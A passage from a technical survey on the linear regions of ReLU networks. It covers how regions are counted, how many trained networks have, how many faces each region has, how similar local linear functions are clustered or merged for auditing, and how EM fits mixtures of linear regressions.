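force either $h$ or $\bar h$ to be zero, so $h$ equals $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$. The solver fixes one $z$ after another and abandons a partial pattern as soon as no input fits it. Every complete pattern that survives is an activation region.

*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates the number of regions by adding random parity constraints, such as a requirement that an odd number of certain units be on. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining activation patterns. If some patterns usually remain after $r$ constraints, the network probably has at least on the order of $2^r$ regions. For networks with many regions, this was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting, but it gives only a lower bound that holds with a stated probability.

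Other methods work through the network layer by layer. The first layer's units cut the input space into pieces. Inside each piece, the second layer's weighted sums are linear in the input, so the second layer's units make flat cuts too, and the same holds for later layers. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, split the space in this way and drop a piece as soon as it turns out to be empty, so they don't have to examine every pattern that would extend it. Their example network has two hidden units and an output clipped below at 0 and above at 1. This makes $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ combinations, but only four of them cover any area. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of units. They list the regions in order to translate networks into logical formulas for formal verification. They tested the method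 only on randomly generated networks, so they measured the size of the resulting lists but not how training affects it.

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also works layer by layer, but within each piece it steps from one region to the next. It finds the inequalities that form a region's border, reverses one, and uses a linear program to check whether there is a region on the other side. Chains of shared borders connect all the regions inside a convex piece, so the search eventually reaches every one. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many regions exist, so it is far less than checking every pattern would take when there are few inputs and most patterns never occur.

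Counting every region exactly is usually infeasible when a network has hundreds of inputs. Researchers can instead choose a plane through the input space and count the regions it crosses. SplineCam, a program by Humayun and colleagues, computes this count exactly. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) applied it to planes that each pass through three images from different classes.

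The method that needs the least compute is to run a dataset through the network, record each input's activation pattern and count the different patterns. It works for any network one can run, but it finds only regions that contain a data point. Wei and colleagues cite a result by Balestriero and LeCun that random sampling becomes exponentially less efficient at finding small regions as the input dimension grows.

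| Method | What it finds | Size of network in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Integer programming (Serra and colleagues) | Every region in a box | 22 hidden units, 784 inputs |
| Stepping between neighbours (Wei and colleagues) | Every region in a box | 64 units with five inputs, 128 units with four |
| Exact slices (Muthivhi and van Zyl) | Every region on one plane | On the order of 100,000 weights, image inputs |
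| Recording patterns | Regions that contain data | Any network that one can run |

### Counts in small networks

Serra and colleagues published the first exact region counts for trained networks. They divided 22 units between two hidden layers in all 21 possible ways and trained ten networks on MNIST for each division. The division matters because a narrow first layer restricts what the second layer can do. If the first layer has one unit, the second receives a single number, and their upper bound allows only 23 regions. With 11 units in each layer, the bound is 2,449,868. The trained networks showed a similar asymmetry. The median time to count a network's regions rose by a factor of about 450,000 from the fastest division to the slowest.

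Serra and colleagues also found that the counts were related to the networks' errors among networks with at least four units in each layer. Networks with a narrower layer could have many regions and still perform badly.

Wei and colleagues counted many more regions by using fewer inputs. They trained networks with one hidden layer on random data for 5,000 passes through the data, and counted the regions in a box where every input lies between −1 and 1.

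| Hidden units | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 | 318 | 852 | 2,684 |
| 32 | 218 | 1,864 | 10,663 | 62,027 |
| 64 | 742 | 15,800 | 188,312 | 2,149,855 |

Zaslavsky's formula gives a maximum of 8,303,633 regions over the whole input space for 64 units and five inputs. The counts in the table are between 26% and 46% of the corresponding maxima, even though they exclude any regions outside the box. Training thus did little to simplify the partition. A network with five inputs and 64 units is tiny by modern standards, but its two million regions are still too many for a person to read through.

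Wei and colleagues also report that deeper networks have many more regions, but each extra layer increased the number of units. Their figures allow a rough comparison between networks with 64 units in total. With three inputs, one layer of 64 units had 15,800 regions, two layers of 32 had 12,442, and four layers of 16 had 10,524. With four inputs, the counts were 188,312, 256,653 and 163,502. Arranging the same number of units in more layers made no consistent difference, as Hanin and Rolnick's theorem would suggest.

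Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that information can bypass the block, had a clearer effect. Wei and colleagues trained networks on "two moons", a standard toy problem in which the points form two interlocking crescents. After 100 epochs, a network with four residual connections had 5,658 regions, and the same network without them had 3,796. After 5,000 epochs, the counts were 21,263 and 7,026. Long training can therefore increase the number of regions several-fold, whereas in Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST networks the number stayed near its starting value.

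### Harder tasks and other kinds of training

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, tested whether a network uses more regions when its task is harder. They trained networks to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, and made the task harder by adding points. The networks had three layers of 32 units, the same shape Hanin and Rolnick used for their memorisation task, and began with about 1,151 regions in the box.

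After 10,000 epochs, the average region count was 1,950 for 200 points and 3,929 for 500. It fell to 2,774 for 1,000 points, 1,502 for 2,000, 452 for 5,000 and 68 for 10,000. Qi and colleagues call the decline "expressivity saturation". The name fits only the results from 500 points upward, since the count doubled between 200 and 500.

A larger dataset also means more weight updates per epoch, but this does not explain the difference. Networks trained on 5,000 points had 289 regions after 100 epochs, or about 15,700 updates, while those trained on 200 points still had 1,861 after about 21,000 updates. Changing the optimiser matters more. With 5,000 points, plain stochastic gradient descent left 962 regions, not far below the starting value, instead of 452.

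The networks trained on 10,000 points failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. Their region counts may have collapsed because a network that cannot memorise random labels does best by predicting roughly even odds everywhere, which takes hardly any regions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tasks that are difficult but learnable. The decline was much milder with three inputs, where Qi and colleagues trained for only 100 epochs. Networks with three layers of 32 units went from about 12,657 regions to 12,209 with 10,000 points and to 6,163 with 100,000.

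A low count can therefore be a bad sign. An auditor could read a list of 68 regions, but this network has so few because it didn't learn its task.

Muthivhi and van Zyl kept the images the same and varied the training objective. An ordinary classifier learns from labels, while self-supervised methods don't use them. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, alters each image in two ways and trains the network to represent both versions similarly and other images differently. The classifier had 12,817 regions on a plane through three MNIST digits and an accuracy of 88.0%, while SimCLR had 4,297 regions and an accuracy of 83.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images for which they used a larger network, the classifier had 78,178 regions and an accuracy of 80.1%, while SimCLR had 8,080 regions and an accuracy of 75.7%.

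Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks need substantially fewer regions for comparable accuracy, but the advantage shrinks when the accuracies are closely matched. Supervised contrastive learning, another method that uses labels, reached 83.7% on MNIST with about 7,200 regions, and SimCLR used about 40% fewer regions at that level of accuracy. These accuracies are also low for MNIST, where simple networks usually exceed 97%.

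The number of regions also doesn't track accuracy closely. On Fashion-MNIST, a network trained with labels and a "triplet" objective, which pulls images of the same class together, had 41,413 regions. This was little more than half as many as the classifier had, but the network's accuracy was two points higher. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that keeps one self-supervised method stable, the network began to represent all images alike and lost roughly 95% of its regions within about 150 training steps. As with the random labels, the network with the fewest regions had stopped distinguishing its inputs.

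### Regions that contain data

Most of the regions in these counts contain no data. Wei and colleagues' datasets have 200 points, so at most 200 of the 2,149,855 regions in their largest single-layer network can contain a training example. Each of Muthivhi and van Zyl's planes passes through three real images, and nearly every other point on it is a blend of those three.

An auditor who cares only about plausible inputs can count just the regions that contain points from a dataset, but in a network of realistic size almost every data point has its own region. Activation regions are convex, so two images share one only if none of the network's thousands of units switches anywhere on the straight line between them.

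Sharing quickly becomes rare as the number of units grows, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that two images put any given unit in different states with a probability of 5%, independently of the other units. With 192 units, the chance that they agree on every unit is about 1 in 19,000. With 1,000 units, it is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. Real units are not independent, and near-duplicate images agree far more often, so the calculation overstates how rare sharing is in small networks. (The next section gives Sattelberg and colleagues' measurement for MNIST.) But in a network with many thousands of units, inputs should rarely share a pattern. Once every input has its own pattern, the count equals the size of the dataset, so doubling the dataset would double the count without any change to the network.

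Serra and colleagues suggested in 2018 that networks with this many regions might generalise poorly, because each training point could have a region to itself. In practice, large networks often classify new images well, even though a new image almost always falls in a region that contained no training example. This would be very unlikely if the functions in different regions were unrelated, so they must at least tend to give the same answers to similar images. That is a reason to hope that many of them can be merged, but there might still be many merged groups, and a person might not be able to describe them.

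### The shape of a region

Even if there are too many regions, each one might be easy to describe. Many of the inequalities in a region's membership rule are redundant because the others already guarantee them. The remaining inequalities correspond to the region's faces, the flat pieces of its border. For example, a triangular region in the plane needs only three inequalities, however many units the network has.

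Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, studied how many faces each region has. They unofficially call a region simple if it has fewer faces than half the number of units in the network. They estimated the number of faces by moving in random directions from a point inside the region and recording which boundaries they hit. They found that regions are simple both before and after training, although they could construct networks whose regions have very many faces. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the input dimension limits the average number of faces. In their explanation, later layers mostly cut regions that are already small. A region gains many faces only if several of these cuts meet inside it, which seldom happens.

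For a single layer in general position, the average can be calculated directly. The hyperplane of each unit is itself cut into pieces by the other hyperplanes, and each piece is a face of the two regions on either side. If $R(n, d)$ is Zaslavsky's count for $n$ units and $d$ inputs, the average number of faces is therefore

$$\frac{2n \, R(n-1, d-1)}{R(n, d)}.$$

With 64 units and five inputs this is about 9.8. The average membership rule shrinks from 64 inequalities to about ten, each with five coefficients, and an auditor could read such a rule for a particular loan applicant. Muthivhi and van Zyl's slices are consistent with this, as their regions have about 3.5 sides on average.

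The improvement disappears for images. A bounded region in a space of 784 dimensions must have at least 785 faces, just as a bounded region in the plane needs at least three sides. A region with 785 faces easily counts as simple in a network with 10,000 units, but its membership rule would still contain more than 600,000 coefficients, and even short rules do not reduce the number of regions.

### Many regions for a few behaviours

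A region count measures how finely a network divides its inputs. Researchers can use it to compare networks on this measure or to detect that training has gone wrong, but not to count distinct behaviours, as the parabola example shows.

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues illustrates how large the gap can be after training. They trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce one-input functions made of a known number of straight pieces. A handful of units could in principle produce four pieces, but the smallest network that stayed within 0.02 of a four-piece function everywhere, in at least two of three training runs, had 108 units. For functions with 24 or 32 pieces, even 192 units were not enough.

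The network with 108 units would have around a hundred regions under Hanin and Rolnick's rule of about one region per unit along a line. But four linear functions describe it completely at a tolerance of 0.02, and the membership rule only has to identify which of four intervals contains the input. An auditor who started from the regions would have to compare their linear functions to discover this.

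## Merging regions that compute nearly the same function

The direct way to test whether a network's regions form a few regimes is to collect the linear functions it applies to real data, group the similar ones, and see how well a few group averages reproduce its behaviour. Early results on small problems are mixed. Sattelberg and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of eight units to distinguish points in a circle from points in a surrounding ring. They identified 90 linear functions and plotted the coefficients of each as a point, and the points formed a few clumps. On a harder problem, with four circles and rings in an XOR layout, the points from a network of the same size did not clump in this way.

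### Clustering the functions of image classifiers

Sattelberg and colleagues then trained five networks on the MNIST digits: a dense network with a single layer of 128 units, two small convolutional networks of the same design, and two much deeper networks designed for photographs, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. Even in simple MNIST networks, fewer than 1% of the training images shared a region with another image, so the 60,000 images gave almost 60,000 different linear functions to group.

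An MNIST network has ten outputs, one score per digit. Sattelberg and colleagues computed the Jacobian and the constants for every training image, which gave ten linear functions per image, each with one weight per pixel and a constant. They then clustered the functions for each output separately with k-means, which searches for $k$ centres that make the squared distances from the functions to their nearest centres small. Each centre is the average of the functions assigned to it, so it is also a linear function.

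To classify a test image $x$, they first computed the network's own function at $x$ for each output $j$, with weights $w_j(x)$ and constant $b_j(x)$. They found the closest centre,

$$c_j(x) = \arg\min_{k} \big\| (w_j(x), b_j(x)) - (\bar w_{j,k}, \bar b_{j,k}) \big\|,$$

and replaced the network's score with the score from that centre,

$$\hat f_j(x) = \bar w_{j,c_j(x)} \cdot x + \bar b_{j,c_j(x)}.$$

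The predicted digit was the one with the highest score. The table gives Sattelberg and colleagues' results as the percentage of the 10,000 test images classified correctly.

| Clusters per output | Dense | Convolutional 1 | Convolutional 2 | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 63.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 100 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
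| 1,000 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 89.8 |
| 10,000 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Original network | 96.0 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

With one cluster, every image gets the same averaged function. The dense network keeps most of its accuracy, so it behaves much like a linear classifier, while Inception and ResNet fall roughly to chance. With ten clusters per output, Inception recovers to 96.6%, above the original dense network's 96.03%. The convolutional networks need about 10,000 clusters to pass that mark, and ResNet never reaches it.

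The dense network is a weak baseline, though, and none of the five networks regains its full accuracy when clustered. Inception makes 92 errors on the test images, and its ten-cluster version makes 340. With 10,000 clusters, or one for every six training images, the clustered version still makes 248.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of fidelity, because it compares the clustered version with the true labels instead of with the network. Given the two Inception accuracies, the network and its ten-cluster version disagree on between 2.5% and 4.3% of the test images, depending on how much their errors overlap. An auditor would want to know which images these are.

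ResNet's poor results may be partly due to how k-means measures distance. It counts every coefficient equally, including the weights of corner pixels that are black in practically every image and so have almost no effect on the scores. Two functions can be far apart by this measure and still score real digits similarly. Sattelberg and colleagues describe ResNet's weights, shown as pictures, as somewhat noisy, and they leave open whether the network is irreducibly complex or needs a better method of simplification.

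Another of their experiments suggests that ResNet's functions are orderly even though they don't cluster. For each pair of networks and each output, they fitted a single matrix to convert the first network's function for each image into an approximation of the second network's function for that image. In the 2020 preprint, Sattelberg and colleagues report that ResNet's functions, converted to imitate Inception's, classified 98.4% of the test images correctly. They add that some agreement is expected because all the networks learned the same task.

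### Why ten clusters are not ten regimes

Sattelberg and colleagues conclude that Inception's mapping can be approximated reasonably well by "as few as 10 regions". But they clustered each of the ten outputs separately, and ten clusters per output makes 100 linear functions, as they acknowledge in the caption to the preprint's table. Each image is described by a list of ten cluster labels, one for each output, and there are $10^{10}$ possible lists. Only ten lists would occur if the ten clusterings divided the images in the same way, but nearly every test image could have its own list if the clusterings were unrelated. The accuracies are compatible with either case.

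The membership rule is a more serious problem. The formula for $c_j(x)$ uses the network's own function at $x$, so finding an image's regime requires running the network on the image and computing the network's Jacobian there. This is acceptable for explaining a decision the network has already made, but an auditor can't use the rule to learn in advance which kinds of image belong to which regime.

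The rule that assigns inputs to clusters can also perform the whole computation, as it did for the five local models that ignored their input. For example, a network could output exactly 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, with outputs that stay constant for small changes to any image. Its linear functions would have slopes of zero and differ only in their constants. With one cluster per output, every image would receive the same ten scores and therefore the same answer, so the accuracy would be about 10%. With two clusters per output, the accuracy would be perfect, but only because assigning an image to its clusters already means recognising the digit.

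Inception's results look similar. Its single averaged function classified 974 test images correctly, exactly the number of eights in the test set, so it probably returned "8" for every image. Using ten clusters raised the accuracy to 96.6%. Some of this gain may come from slopes that describe how Inception treats different kinds of image, and some from cluster labels that already contain the answer. Setting the slopes of the centres to zero and measuring the remaining accuracy could separate the two, as could training a simple classifier, like the explanatory gate of Cheng and colleagues, to predict the clusters from the pixels.

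In the preprint, Sattelberg and colleagues say that they had no way to turn the clusters into a simpler network and offer the method only for analysis. Their experiment shows that many of the linear functions in some networks are redundant, but it doesn't produce a set of regimes that could stand in for the network. (Methods that merge regions into a stand-alone mixture of linear models come later.)

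### Merging within a fixed tolerance

One can fix a tolerance and count the groups that result, instead of choosing the number of groups in advance. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) does this for small networks. It begins with occupancy, the number of regions that contain at least one data point divided by the number of data points. Occupancy is 1 when every point has a region to itself and lower when points share regions.

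The networks had three hidden layers of equal width and learned to classify MNIST images. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most, had first reduced the images to between 2 and 20 numbers. The table shows the occupancy for the 10,000 test images.

| Units per layer | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
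| 15 | 0.049 | 0.518 | 0.743 | 0.783 |
| 25 | 0.124 | 0.874 | 0.954 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.317 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

With ten inputs and 150 units in total, almost every image already has its own region, so the study merges regions that compute similar functions.

The merging rule compares the slopes from the inputs to the last hidden layer. Let $A$ and $A'$ be the matrices of these slopes in two regions. The rule allows the regions to merge if the same units in the last hidden layer are on in both, and if

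$$\frac{\|A - A'\|_F}{\tfrac12\left(\|A\|_F + \|A'\|_F\right)} \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The left-hand side is 0 for identical matrices and 2 for exactly opposite ones, and the study recommends values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.2 and 0.5. An algorithm goes through the regions in order, adding each to the first group whose original member is close enough, or starting a new group if there is none. The compression ratio is the number of groups divided by the number of regions.

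Networks with two or three inputs compressed easily, with the ratio dropping sharply even at a tolerance of 0.1. With 15 or 20 inputs, it stayed near 1 until the tolerance reached about 0.2 or 0.3.

To see the effect of width, the study measured how many bits of information an image's group gives about its digit, up to a maximum of 3.319. A partition that isolates every image reaches this maximum even if the network has learned nothing, so a lower value after merging shows that the rule has joined regions containing different digits. At a tolerance of 0.5 and with ten or more inputs, the information fell short of the maximum by 0.27 to 0.43 bits in networks with 15 units per layer, by 0.03 to 0.07 bits with 25 units, and by at most 0.004 bits with 50. The study concludes that nearly every region in the widest networks has its own linear operator (matrix of slopes).

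Part of this result may come from the rule itself. Regions can't merge if their last hidden layers differ in even one unit, however little that unit affects the output, and with 50 units in the last layer, few images will match on all of them. For the same reason, the compression ratio of a network's first layer is always exactly 1. Sattelberg and colleagues' dense network has only one hidden layer, so the rule would merge none of its regions, yet a single averaged function still classified 86.8% of the digits correctly. The rule can therefore separate regions because of internal differences that may barely affect the output.

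Some of the smaller networks ended up with few enough groups for a person to read through. Networks with three layers of five units learned to distinguish malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements of cell nuclei, and they classified 97.4% of the held-out samples correctly. The 114 held-out samples lay in 21 regions on average, and merging at a tolerance of 0.3 gave a compression ratio of 0.68, which leaves about 14 groups. Another task was to sort points in a plane into seven classes arranged in crescents, rings and blobs. Networks with three layers of 25 units placed 2,000 points in about 607 regions, and merging reduced these to roughly 230 groups, which is still a long list for a problem with two inputs.

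These group counts are also slightly arbitrary because they depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the regions. Region A can be within the tolerance of B, and B within that of C, while A and C are too far apart. Over 15 random orders at a tolerance of 0.3, the number of groups typically varied by two, but in the worst case by 84.

### Slopes without constants

The merging rule leaves out the constant term of each linear function. For the sawtooth made from 20 copies of the tent function, it would merge 1,048,576 pieces into four groups, a compression ratio of about 0.000004, because the slope arriving at the last layer is either $2^{19}$ or $-2^{19}$ and the second unit there is either on or off. Yet on the rising pieces the function is $2^{20}x - 2m$, with a different whole number $m$ for each piece. Applying one piece's constant to another could give an error of around a million,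 although the true output is always between 0 and 1.

So the compression ratio indicates how many sets of slopes a network uses, a number that may be far smaller than the number of linear regimes. The slopes are enough for some questions, such as when an auditor needs only their signs to check whether a higher income ever lowers a loan applicant's score. But the constants also affect who gets a loan, and regions with equal slopes but different constants don't share a single local model.

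The study also included a control in which networks were trained on randomly permuted labels. In the seven-class task, normally trained networks with 25 units per layer classified 99.5% of the test points correctly, and their merged groups gave 2.36 bits of information about the true class, out of a possible 2.64. Networks trained on permuted labels classified only 15.9% of the points correctly, but their merged groups still gave 2.33 bits. Each class in this data occupies its own part of the plane, so almost any fine partition separates the classes. Finding that each group contains mostly one kind of input therefore does not show that the network has learned to distinguish those kinds.

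The control did reveal a difference in narrower networks, with five units per layer, where shuffling the labels reduced the information after merging from 1.83 bits to 1.10. Shuffling had no consistent effect on the compression ratio. It raised the ratio from 0.38 to 0.65 in the wide networks, as one would expect if learning a real pattern made regions more alike, but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.66 in the narrow ones.

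### Readable clusters in larger networks

Both studies compare linear functions directly. Black and colleagues instead looked for shared meaning in the regions of larger networks, an approach they call the polytope lens. A polytope is a shape with flat faces, such as an activation region. They examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They collected the activations within a layer on different inputs and grouped them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters and leaves isolated points unassigned.

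Most of the clusters had a single recognisable meaning. Some in InceptionV1 corresponded to particular kinds of animal, and some in the later layers of GPT-2 corresponded to strings of DNA or specific emotional states. Clustering the activation patterns also produced interpretable groups. One cluster in an early layer of GPT-2 contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for the patients in medical trials. GPT-2's activation function is smooth, so its on/off patterns only approximate true regions.

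These clusters are weak evidence for a small number of regimes. Networks tend to represent similar inputs with similar activations, and Black and colleagues expect any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations to find readable clusters. They did not test whether one linear function per cluster could reproduce the network's outputs. The readable examples also don't show that the clusters cover most inputs, since HDBSCAN can leave many inputs outside every cluster.

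Black and colleagues made three predictions to test the lens further. One was that a direction in activation space with several unrelated meanings would pass through several regions with one meaning each. To test a strong version of this idea, they used a standard technique to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 and compared them with the clusters. Most of the directions already had a single meaning. Some features thus seem to keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer, and can be described without mentioning regions.

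The second prediction was that region boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues measured this density by counting the units that differed between the activations of two images and dividing by the distance between those activations. In the trained network, the density was lower within classes than between them, and the difference grew towards the output. The untrained network showed no such difference. This fits the idea that networks process members of a class more uniformly, but the effect was small.

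Black and colleagues also expected the predicted class to change where scaling an activation up or down made it cross many boundaries. This was only partly true. Boundaries were densest at about half the activation's original size, but the predicted class often changed at large sizes, where there were few boundaries. They suggest that a large activation can move a long way even if the function applied to it changes only slightly. An auditor therefore can't assume that a network's decisions stay the same wherever boundaries are sparse.

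The online discussion of the paper raised a difficulty specific to language models. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before each feed-forward layer, the part of the model to which the lens applies most directly. LayerNorm rescales every vector to a standard length, so vectors that differ only in length become identical. Sharkey, one of the paper's lead authors, agreed that this should encourage a network to store meaning in directions instead of regions, but replied that the two can coexist. For instance, if every boundary passed through the origin, each region would be a set of directions.

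*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, a follow-up post, develops the objection. It calls a direction monosemantic if a feed-forward layer applies the same linear function to every vector along it, and shows that LayerNorm guarantees this. Changing only a vector's length therefore cannot move it into a different region. A commenter pointed out, and the post's author accepted, that adding a feature to a vector that already contains others changes its direction and may move it into a different region.

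Clustering also has a more general limit, because each combination of features would need its own cluster. Black and colleagues acknowledge that clustering effectively allows only one feature to be active at a time, which is not ideal for breaking a network's behaviour into parts. They propose looking instead for directions in the activation patterns that can be combined, which brings the lens closer to Olah's approach.

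### Removing boundaries from a network

Another way to merge regions is to change the network to remove the boundaries between them. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) removes units that are on for every input by passing their inputs directly to the next layer and multiplying the two sets of weights together. The outputs stay exactly the same. A unit that is always off can be deleted.

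*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* goes further and accepts small errors. The work comes from chemical engineering, where networks form part of larger optimisation problems and solvers may have to search many activation patterns. The method first adjusts the biases of units that are almost always off so it can delete them. It then merges units that tend to switch on and off together, and finally makes units that are almost always on permanently linear. It also corrects for some of the error these changes cause. In a problem that combined three networks, each modelling a chemical process, the reduced networks cut the solver's time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference.

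Unlike clustering, this produces a working network with fewer regions, but it removes the boundaries that matter least. A unit that is off for all but a few inputs separates only those few from the rest, so deleting it hardly changes how the remaining data divide into regions. The same work cites Gamba and colleagues (2022), who found that many linear regions in trained networks are locally redundant because their functions are similar, which is more promising for merging.

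Some recent work uses similarity between linear functions for other purposes. *Flat oceans* (2026) groups data points when the functions the later layers apply to them differ by no more than a tolerance, much as the occupancy study does. It uses the groups to analyse why a trained network has fewer independent ways to change its outputs than its size would suggest. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) calls each region's function a local "expert" and summarises it by a vector, the centroid, to look for features as directions.

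*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rewrites the inputs and outputs of a language model's feed-forward layer as features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then examines how single output features respond to single input features. Of 10,000 such relations, 88% were linear, and another 10% had a threshold at which the output feature switched on. This suggests that a layer with an enormous number of regions can consist largely of simple relations between features. It doesn't show that the layer as a whole has few regimes, because each relation involves only one input and one output feature.

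## The statistics of finding a few regimes in data

An auditor can also collect pairs of inputs and outputs, without examining the network's internals, and look for $K$ linear relations that fit them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s. Their methods nearly always return $K$ relations, so it is hard to tell whether the data contain $K$ regimes or the method has cut a smooth curve into $K$ pieces.

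### Three models of regimes

Quandt (1958) considered a regression whose coefficients change once, at an unknown time. For each possible switching time, the method fits one regression to the earlier data and another to the later data. It then keeps the time that makes the observed data most probable (the one with the highest likelihood). Later models replaced time with other ways of setting each data point's label, the number identifying its regime.

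In a mixture of linear regressions, the label is hidden and random. In a later paper, Quandt assumed that each data point comes from one regression with probability $\lambda$ and from the other with probability $1 - \lambda$, whatever its input.

In a switching regression, an observed variable or a hidden state determines which regime each observation belongs to. *The Estimation of Structural Shifts by Switching Regressions* (Goldfeld and Quandt, 1973) describes a wage model by Hamermesh whose coefficients change when consumer prices rise by more than 2% a year. The paper also lets the regime follow a Markov chain, in which the probability of each regime depends on the previous regime. This version suits sequences, such as those processed by recurrent networks.

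In piecewise affine regression, the label depends only on where the input lies. Lauer (2015), in *On the complexity of piecewise affine system identification*, writes the model as

$$f(x) = w_{h(x)} \cdot x + b_{h(x)}, \qquad h(x) = \arg\max_k \,(v_k \cdot x + c_k).$$

The rule $h$ has the same form as the explanatory gate of Cheng and colleagues. A ReLU network is a piecewise affine function, so a piecewise affine model has the right form for an auditor. Such a model assigns a new loan applicant to a regime before the output is known, when a mixture gives only the probability of each regime.

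The names vary between authors. *Clusterwise linear regression modeling with soft scale constraints* gives "switching regression" as another name for the mixture, while Lauer uses the term when the labels change arbitrarily from one data point to the next.

### One round of the EM algorithm

Suppose regime $k$ has probability $\lambda_k$, and outputs scatter around its linear relation with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. The log-likelihood of $n$ data points under the mixture is

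$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\lambda_k}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_i - w_k \cdot x_i - b_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Fitting the model would take $K$ ordinary regressions if the labels were known, and the probable labels would be easy to calculate if the regressions were known. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

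Suppose we use EM to fit two lines through the origin, $y = a_1 x$ and $y = a_2 x$, to four points on the graph of $|x|$. We start from $a_1 = 0.5$, $a_2 = -0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and equal probabilities. EM first divides each point between the lines according to how well each line fits it.

| Input | Output | Error of line 1 | Error of line 2 | Share of line 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.018 |
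| −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.982 |

In the last row, the two errors have weights $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$ and $e^{-9/2} = 0.011$, so the share of line 1 is $0.607/(0.607 + 0.011) = 0.982$. EM then refits each line by a regression that weights the points by these shares. With $r_i$ for the share of line 1 in point $i$, the new slope is

$$a_1 = \frac{\sum_i r_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i r_i x_i^2} = \frac{4.318}{5} = 0.864,$$

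and by symmetry $a_2$ becomes $-0.864$. The probabilities stay at ½, and $\sigma$ falls to 0.80 because the new lines fit better. The next two rounds give slopes of ±0.975 and ±1.000.

EM has recovered both lines, but the fitted model only assigns each a probability of ½. It doesn't include the rule that one line applies to positive inputs and the other to negative ones. An auditor would have to find that rule separately, by checking which inputs have a high share for each line.

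### Bad starting points and ambiguous data

If both lines had started with a slope of 0, every share would have been ½, so both regressions would have used the same weights and the lines would have stayed identical. Starts like this are easy to avoid with two lines. *Structural Properties, Cycloid Trajectories and Non-Asymptotic Guarantees of EM Algorithm* (Luo and Hashemi, 2025) studies two regressions with opposite coefficients, as in the example, and proves that EM converges from arbitrary starting points when the data contain no noise. Progress is slow while the estimate is nearly at right angles to the true coefficients and very fast once it is close to them.

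With more regimes, EM can settle on a poor answer, such as fitting two lines to one group of points and a single line to two other groups. Luo and Hashemi cite a proof that, in mixtures of three or more normal distributions, EM with a random start often gets stuck at solutions that can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. *Global convergence analysis of mixtures of Exponential densities* (2026) describes a similar limit for mixtures of regressions. EM has been proven to converge from a distant start when there are two regressions, but the result for more than two covers only starts near the solution and requires a strong enough signal. Practitioners therefore run EM from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

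Fitting too many regimes also reduces accuracy. *Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2025) fits two regressions to data that contain only one. When the regressions' fixed probabilities are clearly unequal, the coefficient error shrinks like $(d/n)^{1/2}$ for $n$ data points and $d$ inputs. When they are nearly equal, it shrinks only like $(d/n)^{1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

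Even the best solution may not be unique. Suppose that all inputs are 0 or 1, and that at either input the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two flat lines $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ fit these data perfectly, and so do the crossing lines $y = x$ and $y = 1 - x$. More observations at 0 and 1 can't distinguish the two pairs, but a single observation at $x = 2$ would, because the flat lines predict 0 or 1 there and the crossing lines predict 2 or −1.

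Hennig (2000), in *Identifiability of Models for Clusterwise Linear Regression*, constructed examples of this ambiguity in mixtures of regressions with normal errors, where statisticians had long believed it could not arise. Noel and Schiltz, in *Identifiability of Finite Mixture Models with underlying Normal Distribution*, extend Hennig's results to curves. They show that the answer is unique if $K$ is smaller than the number of hyperplanes needed to cover all the inputs. With one input, a hyperplane is a single value, so for two lines the condition requires at least three different input values.

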